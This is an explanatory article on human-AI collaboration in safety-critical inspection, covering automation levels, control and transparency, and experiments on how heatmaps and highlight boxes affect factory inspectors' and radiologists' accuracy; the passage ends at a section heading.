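# Human-AI collaboration in safety-critical inspection: balancing transparency, control and automation

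## Inspection work and the guidance on sharing it with AI

Inspection means examining a product, a structure or a body for signs that something is wrong. Factory staff check welds, castings and circuit boards for defects, radiologists read X-rays and other scans for disease, and railway staff look for worn or broken track. Many of them now work with AI systems that take in a photograph, a scan or a stream of sensor readings and output a score for how likely a defect or disease is. The person who makes the judgment is called the inspector, though for medical scans the usual word is reader.

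Mistakes in inspection work can hurt people. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on AI in industries where a failure may kill or seriously injure someone, or seriously damage the environment or property. Its examples include construction, healthcare, energy and transport.

The designer of an AI system for such work makes separate choices about transparency, control and automation. Transparency is how much the system shows the inspector about its output and limits: a bare verdict, a score, its past error rate, or a heatmap that colours the image areas behind a prediction. Control is what the inspector can change or overrule, from a single verdict to the settings of the whole machine. Automation is which steps the system carries out without human action. Under decision support, the AI gives a prediction and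 a human decides every case. Under triage, the AI's score determines how much human attention a case gets. Under autonomous reporting, the AI issues the result for some cases without a human looking at them.

Designers can choose the levels of automation, transparency and control separately, although products tend to bundle these choices. A production line could combine high automation and transparency with little control by rejecting parts automatically and displaying a heatmap for every rejection, but giving the operator no way to retrieve a part. A radiology program could do the reverse, suggesting a diagnosis without explanation and leaving every decision to the radiologist.

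### Rare defects and unequal errors

Inspectors examine many images, and few show defects. The two kinds of error have very different consequences. A false alarm leads to a second look, a scrapped part, or a worried patient and another test. A miss can mean a brake component that fails in use or a cancer that a doctor finds a year late. False alarms still matter, because in large numbers they take up working hours and lead people to disregard the alarm.

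Sensitivity, also called the detection rate, is the share of defective or diseased cases that an inspection flags. Specificity is the share of sound or healthy cases that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. An AI system gives each case a score, so someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case.

In a hypothetical example, a factory makes 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective, and checks them with an AI system that has 93% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

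| | AI flags the part | AI passes the part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Sound | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 291 | 9,709 | 10,000 |

Only 93 of the system's 291 alarms are real, about one in three. Its specificity is 98%, but sound parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on sound parts produces more false alarms than true ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 parts were defective, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real.

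Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is almost useless here because a machine that passed every part without looking would score 99%, while the AI scores just under 98%. Balanced accuracy is more informative, giving that machine 50% and the AI 95.5%. However, each missed defect lowers balanced accuracy by as much as 99 false alarms do, a weighting that nobody at the factory chose and that results from there being 99 sound parts for every defective one.

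Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 98% and cuts specificity to 90%. The system now misses 2 defects instead of 7, but raises 990 false alarms instead of 198. That is about 158 extra false alarms for each extra defect found. Balanced accuracy falls to 94%, but accuracy figures alone can't determine whether the change is worthwhile. A maker of brake discs might accept it, while a maker of plastic cups would not.

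Seven of the 9,709 parts that the AI passed are defective, or roughly one in 1,400. If an inspector also checks these parts and catches 80% of the defects, an average of 1.4 defective parts still leave the factory. With the same AI, an inspector who trusts the system and catches only 20% lets through 5.6, four times as many. The 80% figure may be too high, because the defects that an AI misses could well be the faint ones that people miss too.

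The second inspector shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers have measured this bias in radiologists. Bach and colleagues trace such over-reliance to the limits on how much information a person can process. People save effort with rules of thumb, which serve experienced staff well in simple, familiar situations. The invented factory encourages such a rule because an inspector who agrees with every "pass" verdict is right more than 99.9% of the time. Bach and colleagues list two other sources of over-reliance that matter for design: the order or timing of advice, and a readiness to favour explanations that seem faithful to how the system works. The second complicates transparency, since designers often add explanations to help people catch errors.

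### When two are worse than one

Most shared systems are built in the hope of complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI together do better than either does alone. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, describes it as human and machine intelligence making up for each other's limits. For example, a factory inspector who finds 80% of defects alone might work with an AI that finds 93%. If the inspector confirms every real alarm and catches four-fifths of the defects the AI misses, together they find 98.6%.

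But the inspector can also make detection worse. If the same person wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten, 9.3 defects that the AI caught will be missed. Adding the remaining 1.4 makes 10.7 misses, compared with 7 for the AI alone. The pair might still be worth having, because the inspector would be useful for clearing away the 198 false alarms.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) reports the results of a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which pooled 106 experiments. Human-AI combinations usually beat humans working alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In decision tasks, which include inspection, the loss was 0.27. Compared with the better partner alone, the combination gained 0.46 where humans outperformed the AI and lost 0.54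 where the AI outperformed humans.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, states more bluntly that human-AI teams underperform the AI alone on judgement tasks. This slightly overstates the meta-analysis's finding, because the human was sometimes the better partner. The experiments also predate the newest models and included many tasks unrelated to inspection, such as creating content. They do establish that designers have to demonstrate complementarity for a given task, and that outperforming the unaided inspector is a much easier standard to meet.

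### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were debating how to divide work between people and machines long before modern AI. The best-known scheme is a list of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Shneiderman (2020) reprints the list in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, mainly to criticize it. The table paraphrases each level and adds an invented inspection example.

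| Level | What the computer does | On an inspection line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The inspector examines every part unaided |
| 2 | Presents all the options | A screen lists every defect type |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | The screen shows the three likeliest types |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The screen shows "crack: reject" |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The machine diverts the part after a button press |
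| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | The machine diverts the part after five seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The machine diverts the part and displays the event |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | The inspector can open a log |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report | The inspector sees only the events that the software selects |
| 10 | Acts with no regard to the human | The line has no display and no stop button |

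According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that their list of automation levels gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though the original paper was never meant to provide any. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

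The list has two drawbacks for inspection. First, it combines transparency, control and automation into one number. The human loses a veto between levels 6 and 7, which is a change in control, while levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human is told. Second, the list describes a single decision. A triage system that passes clear cases by itself and sends doubtful ones to an inspector runs at level 7 or above for some parts and level 4 for others, so no single level describes the whole system.

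*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by splitting a task into four stages and giving each its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. On an inspection line, these would be taking the image, scoring it, accepting or rejecting the part, and moving the part to the right bin. A factory might fully automate the first two, leave the third to a person and use a robot arm for the fourth, so describing how automated the line is would require a separate answer for each stage.

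Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design first by its effects on the human, among them mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions. They reasoned that automation changes people's work and can add new demands for coordination, even where it appears simply to take a job away. The inspector of the 9,709 passed parts, for example, used to search for defects that turned up once in a hundred parts and now searches for defects that turn up once in 1,400, which is a different and probably duller job.

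Researchers dispute how well the model predicts behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with Kaber, another human-factors researcher, agree with him that models of this sort may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that predictions and observations fail to match. They want the field to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems of real operating environments. The four stages are still a useful way for an inspection designer to describe a system, but choosing the levels of automation requires evidence from the workplace itself.

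### Whether control must fall as automation rises

On the ten-level list, more automation always means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks this view has misled designers for decades. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both in complex, poorly understood tasks. In his scheme, airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because they must act before a person could. Piano playing has high control and low automation because people play for the sake of playing. Clocks and mousetraps have little of either.

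Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump for pain medicine. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. Sensors and software could set the dose, which adds automation, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A trigger gives patients control by letting them release a dose themselves, and it needs a lock that blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger and the safeguards against overdose, adds software that fits the dose to the patient and the disease, and explains the limits to the patient. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

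Shneiderman worries about both too much automation and too much human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview that adopts his two axes, calls these failures over-automation and over-control. His example of over-automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that the software could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. This lack of transparency took away a control that the pilots might have used. To prevent over-control, he recommends interlocks, such as the Positive Train Control systems that keep train drivers from taking curves too fast.

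The disagreement with the older view is partly about words. The four-stage model already allows a machine to do all the analysis while a person makes the decision. The pain pump looks a lot like this, with the patient choosing when to take a dose and the software setting the limits. The rest of the disagreement depends on what control means. If it means that a person decides about each part, then a factory that lets the AI pass 9,709 parts by itself has given up control over those parts, and no screen design will restore it. But the factory can automate more without losing any control if control means the power to set the threshold, reverse a rejection, pull parts for checking and stop the line.

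Shneiderman's everyday examples are of the second kind, which makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is. A camera focuses automatically, but the photographer sees a blurred face at once and taps the screen to correct it. An inspector gets no such signal about a missed defect, because the part looks like every other passed part until it breaks. Shneiderman's design rules include informative feedback and reversible actions, and automatic passing supplies neither unless someone builds it in, for instance by re-examining a random sample. This takes a lot of work when defects are rare. In the invented factory, a sample of 500 passed parts would contain, on average, about a third of one defect, so an auditor would need to re-examine nearly 1,400 parts to expect to find a single miss.

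His claim that both can be high is therefore logically right, but he supports it with examples of good design rather than experiments. He names the lack of objective measures of control and autonomy as a research problem. He also leaves open two difficulties that matter a great deal to inspectors. People lose skills they will need when the automation fails, and they struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act.

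Xu is stricter than Shneiderman and holds that humans must keep final decision-making authority over AI systems, a position close to the duty of human oversight that some laws impose. Both worry that calling AI a "teammate" could lead designers to give up human control, but Shneiderman's framework allows full computer control where speed requires it. The meta-analysis raises a different problem for Xu's rule, since human involvement lowered performance on average in the experiments where the AI was the better judge. One can still want a human to make the final decision, for the sake of responsibility or as protection against a rare disaster, but this may reduce accuracy.

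### Eighteen guidelines for the interface

The levels and axes give little guidance on what should appear on an inspector's screen. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a checklist. The group, mostly from Microsoft, collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research, and reduced them in steps to 18. Under the first two, the system should make clear at first use what it can do and how well. Four cover normal interaction, such as showing information that fits the current task. Five apply when the system is wrong. It should be easy to call up, dismiss and correct, should do less when in doubt, and should make clear why it acted as it did. The last seven cover change over time, including cautious updates, notice of changes, detailed user feedback and global controls over the system's behaviour.

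Several of these guidelines apply directly to inspection. Inspectors should be told how well a system works in more useful terms than a specificity of 98%. On the invented line, about one alarm in three is real and about one passed part in 1,400 is defective. Notice of changes matters because of drift, a change in equipment, products or patients that alters a system's accuracy after testing. The advice to make dismissal easy is more doubtful. It suits unwanted shopping suggestions, but an inspector with 291 alarms to clear, two-thirds of them false, might dismiss a real one just as quickly.

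To test the list, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 practitioners and students of interface design to look for cases where 20 popular products followed or broke each guideline. The products included music recommenders, step counters and voice assistants. The participants found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Three guidelines were notably relevant but poorly implemented: making clear how well the system works, explaining its behaviour, and offering global controls. Popular products were therefore already weak in 2019 on the kinds of transparency and control an inspector would need.

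The test showed that designers can recognise the guidelines in a product, but it did not measure whether people make better decisions with products that follow them. The choice of consumer products also shaped the list. An early draft had separate rules for telling the user when to take over and for falling back on a human where appropriate. The researchers found few examples of either in the products they examined, so they merged both into the guideline on doing less when in doubt. In a hospital triage system, the handover from machine to person is central to the design. Amershi and colleagues expect that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may require specialised guidelines.

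Research in safety-critical industries has not filled the gap. Bach and colleagues found that studies there mostly measure the interaction through users' reports, such as those of their trust, perceptions and attitudes. An inspector who trusts and likes a system may still miss the seven defects.

### When to automate and when to collaborate

More recently, Afroogh and colleagues proposed choosing among three roles for AI based on a task's risk, meaning the consequences of an error, and its complexity, each graded at three levels. They recommend autonomous AI for simple, low-risk tasks and assistive AI, which shares the work with a human, for tasks of moderate risk and complexity. In complex, high-risk tasks, a human leads and adversarial AI looks for weaknesses in the human's judgement. Simple but high-risk tasks, such as dispensing medicine, are given to a machine under strict human supervision.

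Under the grid, a machine would work alone when sorting cups with cosmetic blemishes. It would also inspect welds on a pressure vessel if the defects are easy to recognise, but under close supervision. For a difficult scan, a human reader would reach a conclusion first, and the AI would then challenge it.

For medicine, Afroogh and colleagues draw on Dai and Singh (2023), who studied when AI should be used in a patient's care. They favour using AI as a gatekeeper to screen low-risk patients first, which avoids unnecessary treatment, and as a second opinion after the specialist for high-risk patients, which reduces missed diagnoses. For patients in between, where uncertainty is greatest, leaving the AI out sometimes gave better results. This is hard to reconcile with Afroogh and colleagues' claim that no task justifies leaving humans to work without AI. The advice also mixes two senses of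 risk, the chance of disease and the harm from missing it. A patient who is unlikely to have a disease can still suffer terribly if it is missed, so a low chance of disease does not show that the stakes are low enough to automate.

A bigger omission is that neither axis of the grid records whether the human or the AI is better at the task. In the meta-analysis, their relative ability was a far stronger predictor of the outcome than the type of task (an F statistic of 81.8 against 7.8). Afroogh and colleagues do say that AI roles should follow from how a task fits the technology's capabilities. They also argue for keeping people involved in dangerous work even where the AI is better on average, because people may catch rare errors with very grave consequences. That is plausible, and it can be tested for a given inspection task by running the inspector alone, the AI alone and the two together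 on the same cases, with enough defects to measure how often each misses one.

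## Heatmaps that helped factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran part of this test on working inspectors. They compared an AI system that showed only a score with the same system plus a heatmap, first with workers at a Siemens electronics factory and then with American radiologists. Both groups judged better with the heatmap. With only the score, both did worse than the AI alone.

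The researchers, from ETH Zurich and LMU Munich, registered their hypotheses in advance and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024. The data are older, especially those from the factory experiment, which ran in the summer of 2021.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

At the factory in Zug, Switzerland, each worker judged photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had missing, wrong or faulty components. The workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject them all. The screen showed a faultless board next to each photograph for reference, which is normal practice at Siemens. It also showed the AI's quality score, from 0 (most certainly defective) to 100 (most certainly sound). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them.

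A computer randomly assigned 56 workers, everyone available on one shift, to see either the score alone or the score and a heatmap. Eight were excluded from the analysis, mostly because they ran out of time, which left 22 workers with only the score and 26 with the heatmap as well. Together they made 9,600 judgements.

The radiology experiment followed the same plan and ran online in February and March 2024. Each of 113 radiologists judged whether 50 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a research collection, each showed at least one lung lesion, making 5,650 judgements in all. Seven of the X-rays had a lesion. The score again ran from 0 to 100 with a cutoff of 90, and 52 of the radiologists also saw a heatmap.

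In each experiment, the AI was wrong about five images. It missed two defects or lesions and raised three false alarms.

### How the software drew the heatmaps

The two experiments used different methods. The factory system learned only from photographs of faultless boards, 50 for each of four board types. It compared every new photograph with these using the structural similarity index, a standard measure that compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and rescaled the result to give the quality score. Because it needs no examples of defects, a system like this can flag a fault that nobody has seen before.

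The factory heatmap came from the same kind of comparison, pixel by pixel. Pixels that were very different from anything in the photographs of faultless products appeared yellow or red, and similar ones appeared blue. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a later study with a very similar circuit-board heatmap, warns its participants that such a heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly, but not the defect's cause or type.

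The X-ray system was DenseNet121, a 121-layer neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It turns an image into a stack of small grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. The researchers made the heatmap with Grad-CAM, which weights each grid by how much the network's lung-lesion output would change if the grid's values rose slightly. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted grids, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray. The bright areas are the ones that pushed the network towards predicting a lesion.

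The small grids produce blurry patches. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies, found that gradient methods like this one are fast enough for near real-time inspection but show location only coarsely. For the eight X-rays where the AI predicted a lesion, Senoner and colleagues compared their heatmaps with those from two other methods and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. The choice of method therefore probably mattered little, although all three methods can agree and still highlight the wrong place.

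### What the inspectors gained

The table gives the average for each group. The specificity figures follow from the other two rows.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| **Radiology** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
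| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Specificity | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |

In the factory, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points. This is a rough estimate because there were so few workers, and its standard error of 2.2 points implies a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 12 points. The median error rate fell five-fold, the figure highlighted in the abstract, while the mean fell about three-fold, from 11.4% to 3.7%.

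The average worker with only a score missed 5 of the 28 defective boards and rejected about 8 of the 172 sound ones. With a heatmap, the average worker missed 2 defective boards and rejected less than one sound board. The AI alone would have missed 2 and rejected 3. Workers with heatmaps therefore did better than the AI because they rejected a couple fewer sound boards, while missing just as many defective ones on average.

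Workers took about 5 seconds per board whether they had the heatmap or only the score, with no significant difference between the groups. That comparison leaves out six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had only the score. When Senoner and colleagues included all the excluded workers, the heatmap group's gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points, so the uneven exclusions don't explain the gain.

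The radiologists gained 4.7 points with the heatmap (95% confidence interval about 1 to 8), entirely from fewer false alarms. Those with only the score wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays, compared with about 10 for those with the heatmap. The detection rate stayed at 90.4%, which Senoner and colleagues attribute to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

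### Whether the pair beat the machine

In radiology, whether people with heatmaps did better than the AI depends on how much a missed lesion should count. The AI judged 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly, or 90%, while radiologists got about 79% right with heatmaps and about 71% without. The radiologists with heatmaps had higher balanced accuracy than the AI because they found more lesions. With only 7 lesions among the 50 X-rays, that measure counts each miss as much as six false alarms.

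That may well be acceptable when a lesion could be cancer. But lesions are far rarer in ordinary practice. According to the article, lung nodules appear on roughly one chest X-ray in 500, so 20 of every 10,000 X-rays would show one. If radiologists performed as they did with heatmaps, they would find 18 of the 20 and raise about 2,300 false alarms, while the AI would find 14 and raise about 700. No hospital would accept radiologists who called back almost a quarter of their healthy patients. The experiment seems to have made participants unusually ready to see lesions, perhaps because lesions appeared often and were all that participants were asked about.

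The comparison with the AI also depends on very few images. If the AI had caught one more lesion, its balanced accuracy would have been 89.4%, well above the radiologists' 83.8%. If it had caught one more defect in the factory task, its balanced accuracy would have been 97.3%, again higher than that of the people with heatmaps. The random assignment supports the comparison between people with and without heatmaps much better than it supports any ranking of people against the AI.

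The AI alone also used a fixed cutoff of 90. At a stricter cutoff, it might have matched the radiologists' detection rate, but it isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether it would then have raised more or fewer false alarms than they did.

### Following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones

An inspector working with an AI can reject a correct prediction, often because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. The inspector can also accept a wrong prediction because of automation bias. A heatmap could reduce both errors, or reduce one and increase the other, so it helps to count them separately.

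| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers got better both at following the AI when it was right and at overruling it when it was wrong. The percentage gain was larger for overruling, but about 95% of the reduction in mistakes came from workers overruling a correct AI less often. The AI was right about 195 boards. The average worker with only a score wrongly overruled it on about 13 of them, compared with fewer than 3 for the average worker with a heatmap. The AI was wrong about only 5 boards, and workers without heatmaps caught most of those errors.

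Some of those contradictions were dangerous because workers approved defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged. The published rates imply that the average worker approved more than four such boards with only a score, and about two with a heatmap. A score of 70 gives a worker reason to suspect a board but doesn't show which of its dozens of components to check, so a worker who finds nothing wrong after five seconds may reasonably approve it. A heatmap that highlights one corner makes the search much easier.

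With heatmaps, the radiologists also followed correct predictions more often, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help with both. The drop is small, about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Their registered hypotheses covered following correct predictions but not overruling wrong ones, so the improvement in overruling in the factory and the decline in radiology are both exploratory findings.

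If both rates held and every error counted the same, the heatmaps would do more harm than good only if the AI were wrong on more than half of the X-rays. By that measure, the benefit to the radiologists outweighed the drop. The balance looks worse if the extra uncorrected errors are missed lesions, but the published rates don't separate those from false alarms.

The way the software made the heatmaps might explain the difference. A tiny fault on a circuit board may barely change the score for the whole image but still show up as a yellow spot, so a worker can catch a defect that the AI passed. When the AI rejects a good board, the worker may see that the bright patch is only dust and approve the board. Grad-CAM is less helpful for correcting the AI's errors. If the network doesn't respond to a lesion, the heatmap probably won't highlight it either, which falsely reassures a radiologist who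 looks to the heatmap for guidance.

The heatmap may also highlight the wrong place when the network is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested the same type of network on CheXpert images. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the correct area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points marked by radiologists. Those findings covered several conditions besides lung lesions, so the figure for lesions alone may differ.

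The words "followed" and "overruled" can mislead, because nobody recorded what the inspectors thought before they saw the score. A radiologist who ignored the AI and happened to disagree with it would count as having overruled it. The rates measure agreement with the AI, and only the difference between the two groups shows what the heatmap changed.

Balanced accuracy also varied significantly less among the factory workers who had heatmaps, and among the radiologists who had them. For a factory, this consistency could matter nearly as much as the higher average, because customers receive boards from the worst inspector as well as the best.

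The workers hardly noticed the benefit. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence in the system at 4.91 without heatmaps and 4.96 with them. They did rate the AI's performance relative to their expectations higher with heatmaps (6.08, compared with 5.00 without), although the AI's scores were identical in both conditions.

### The missing group without AI

Neither experiment had a group of experts working without AI. Senoner and colleagues left it out to have enough people in the two groups they cared about most. The results therefore don't show whether a score without a heatmap helped the Siemens workers. They might have reached more than 88.6% by themselves, which would mean the score made their performance worse.

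A third experiment did include such a group, but its participants were lay people. The researchers recruited 861 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them the same circuit boards. Half dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or met another exclusion rule. The remaining 430 averaged a balanced accuracy of 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap.

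The score helped amateurs, and the heatmap helped them further, raising the share of wrong predictions they overruled from 65.8% to 79.1% and the share of correct ones they followed from 92.9% to 95.2%. They would still have done far better by following the AI every time, which would have given them 95.6%, so this is a clear case of help without complementarity. The amateurs' results don't fill the gap for the experts, who averaged 13.8 years of work experience and needed much less help.

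The experiments also lack a group that received some other form of help. Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap adds no information on the AI's side because the score stays the same. But it gives the inspector a location, which the score doesn't contain. A plain box around the suspicious component might have worked equally well, without explaining how the AI reached its score.

Another simple alternative would have been to tell the workers how accurate the AI was, since they knew only that it could make mistakes. Most of the gain came from trusting correct predictions, so showing them on screen that the system had been right about 195 of 200 boards might have achieved much of it. This might also have encouraged them to stop inspecting the boards themselves, which is a good reason to test it against the heatmap.

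### From half an hour to a working shift

At 5 seconds per board, a session of 200 boards takes about 17 minutes. The radiologists needed around 9 minutes for their 50 X-rays. These sessions were too short for participants to get bored by weeks of correct predictions or to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Longer use could change the result. People who see an AI succeed for months may check its heatmaps less carefully, but they may also use the heatmaps better once they learn which bright spots are harmless.

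Defects were also common, appearing in 14% of the images in both experiments. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would see fewer at work, but argue that this probably made little difference because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be in a factory where one board in a hundred, or in a thousand, is defective. An inspector who has seen only good boards all morning may no longer give a faint yellow patch much attention.

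A more serious limit is that the study tested only five wrong predictions, the same five for every worker. The 26 workers with heatmaps corrected the AI in 126 of 130 cases, all of which involved the same three good boards and two defective ones. The statistics account for differences between workers, but five other mistakes might have been much harder to spot. A company that wants to rely on inspectors to catch its AI's errors would need to test them on dozens of different errors, which means collecting far more images or deliberately choosing hard cases.

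The lead author also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article by Senoner and Feuerriegel, presents explainability as the missing ingredient for AI adoption in manufacturing, and its byline lists Senoner as chief executive of EthonAI, an industrial AI company. Siemens funded one of the other researchers. Random assignment and registered hypotheses limit how much such interests could affect the main result, though an independent replication would be more convincing.

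### Later experiments

Later studies resemble these experiments but do not repeat them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* uses a circuit-board heatmap with the same 0 to 100 score and cutoff, but it measures how well people feel they understand the heatmap and how much they trust it. The Siemens questionnaires showed that such ratings can stay flat while performance changes a great deal.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* also reports a benefit from heatmaps. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. Because the heatmaps always came on the second reading, part of the improvement could come from having seen the images before. Senoner's design avoids this problem by having different people work with and without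 heatmaps.

Other results are less favourable. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, an AI prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), heatmaps led physicians to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation tested. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps quite often make no difference or do harm.

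## What happens when the highlighted area is wrong

A heatmap or a box can mark the wrong place even when the AI's verdict is right. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that deliberately introduced this error into a simulated chocolate factory inspection. When the AI correctly called a mould faulty but drew its box around an intact bar, participants overlooked many more faults than when they saw no box.

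### Chocolate moulds and misplaced boxes

Each experiment had 30 participants from a volunteer pool at Dresden University of Technology, with an average age of 25. They looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and pressed a key to report whether any bar had a small fault, such as an air bubble, a scratch or a fracture. Before each picture, a message stated whether the AI had judged the chocolate faulty. Participants then had five seconds to decide. In half of the experiment, they had only the message. In the other half, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had judged the chocolate faulty.

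The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real AI, so that they could control how often each kind of error occurred. The verdict was right for 80% of the moulds, but for one in eight of those the box was in the wrong place. Nobody told the participants how accurate the system was.

The second experiment was harder because it used only fractures, which participants in the first experiment had found hardest to see, and raised the number of moulds in each half from 90 to 150. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

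| What the AI did | Share of moulds | Exp. 1, no box | Exp. 1, box | Exp. 2, no box | Exp. 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it | 47% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault but marked an intact bar | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Passed a sound mould | 23% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Raised a false alarm | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
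| All moulds | 100% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

The "box" columns cover the half of the experiment in which boxes were available, but no box appeared when the AI judged a mould okay. Apart from the totals, only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the boxes cut errors by half and decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, but they also changed which faults people missed. Of the 100 faulty moulds, the average participant overlooked about 34 without boxes and 17 with them. In about 16 of those 17, the system had failed to put a box on the fault.

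Someone who always followed the AI would have missed 15 of the 100 defective moulds, slightly fewer than the participants with boxes missed. Those participants still made fewer errors overall than the AI (12.5% against 20%), because they wrongly rejected only about 2 of the 50 sound moulds, while the AI rejected 15. The workers at the Siemens factory had outperformed their AI in the same way.

Among the moulds that the AI correctly called faulty in the second experiment, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 moulds and a misplaced one caused about 25. On these figures, more than half of the boxes would have to be misplaced before they did more harm than good. This is only a rough guide, because people who saw that many misplaced boxes would probably stop paying attention to them, and both effects would shrink.

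### Where the participants looked

An eye tracker recorded where participants looked in each picture. When a box was in the wrong place in the second experiment, they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds for the same kind of mould without a box. They looked at the fault in 54% of the moulds with a misplaced box, down from 75% without a box. Since they judged 46% of the moulds with a misplaced box correctly, most of their errors probably came from never looking at the fault rather than from seeing it and deciding it was harmless.

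Participants' total decision time hardly changed, because inspecting the empty box took up the time they saved elsewhere. Few stopped searching altogether. Most searched somewhat less, though the reduction varied widely between people.

Participants checked the highlighted area, found intact chocolate and concluded that the AI was wrong. This differs from the usual automation bias, because anyone who had accepted the AI's verdict without checking would have been right. Müller and colleagues compare the error with an AI that correctly recognises a dog in a photograph but highlights the grass. Nobody would conclude from the misplaced highlight that the photograph contained no dog. But people can spot a dog at a glance, while checking the other 80 chocolate bars takes several seconds of careful searching.

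They suggest two reasons for the mistake. Participants may not have known that a correct decision can come with a wrong explanation, which training could help with. Or they may have been saving effort in a fairly sensible way, in which case the display's design needs more attention than the participants do.

In the second experiment, participants who were shown boxes had about the same error rate when the box was misplaced (54%) as when the AI missed the fault and gave no warning (51%). A correct warning helped participants who saw only the message, but a misplaced box removed that benefit.

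### How a mark narrows the search

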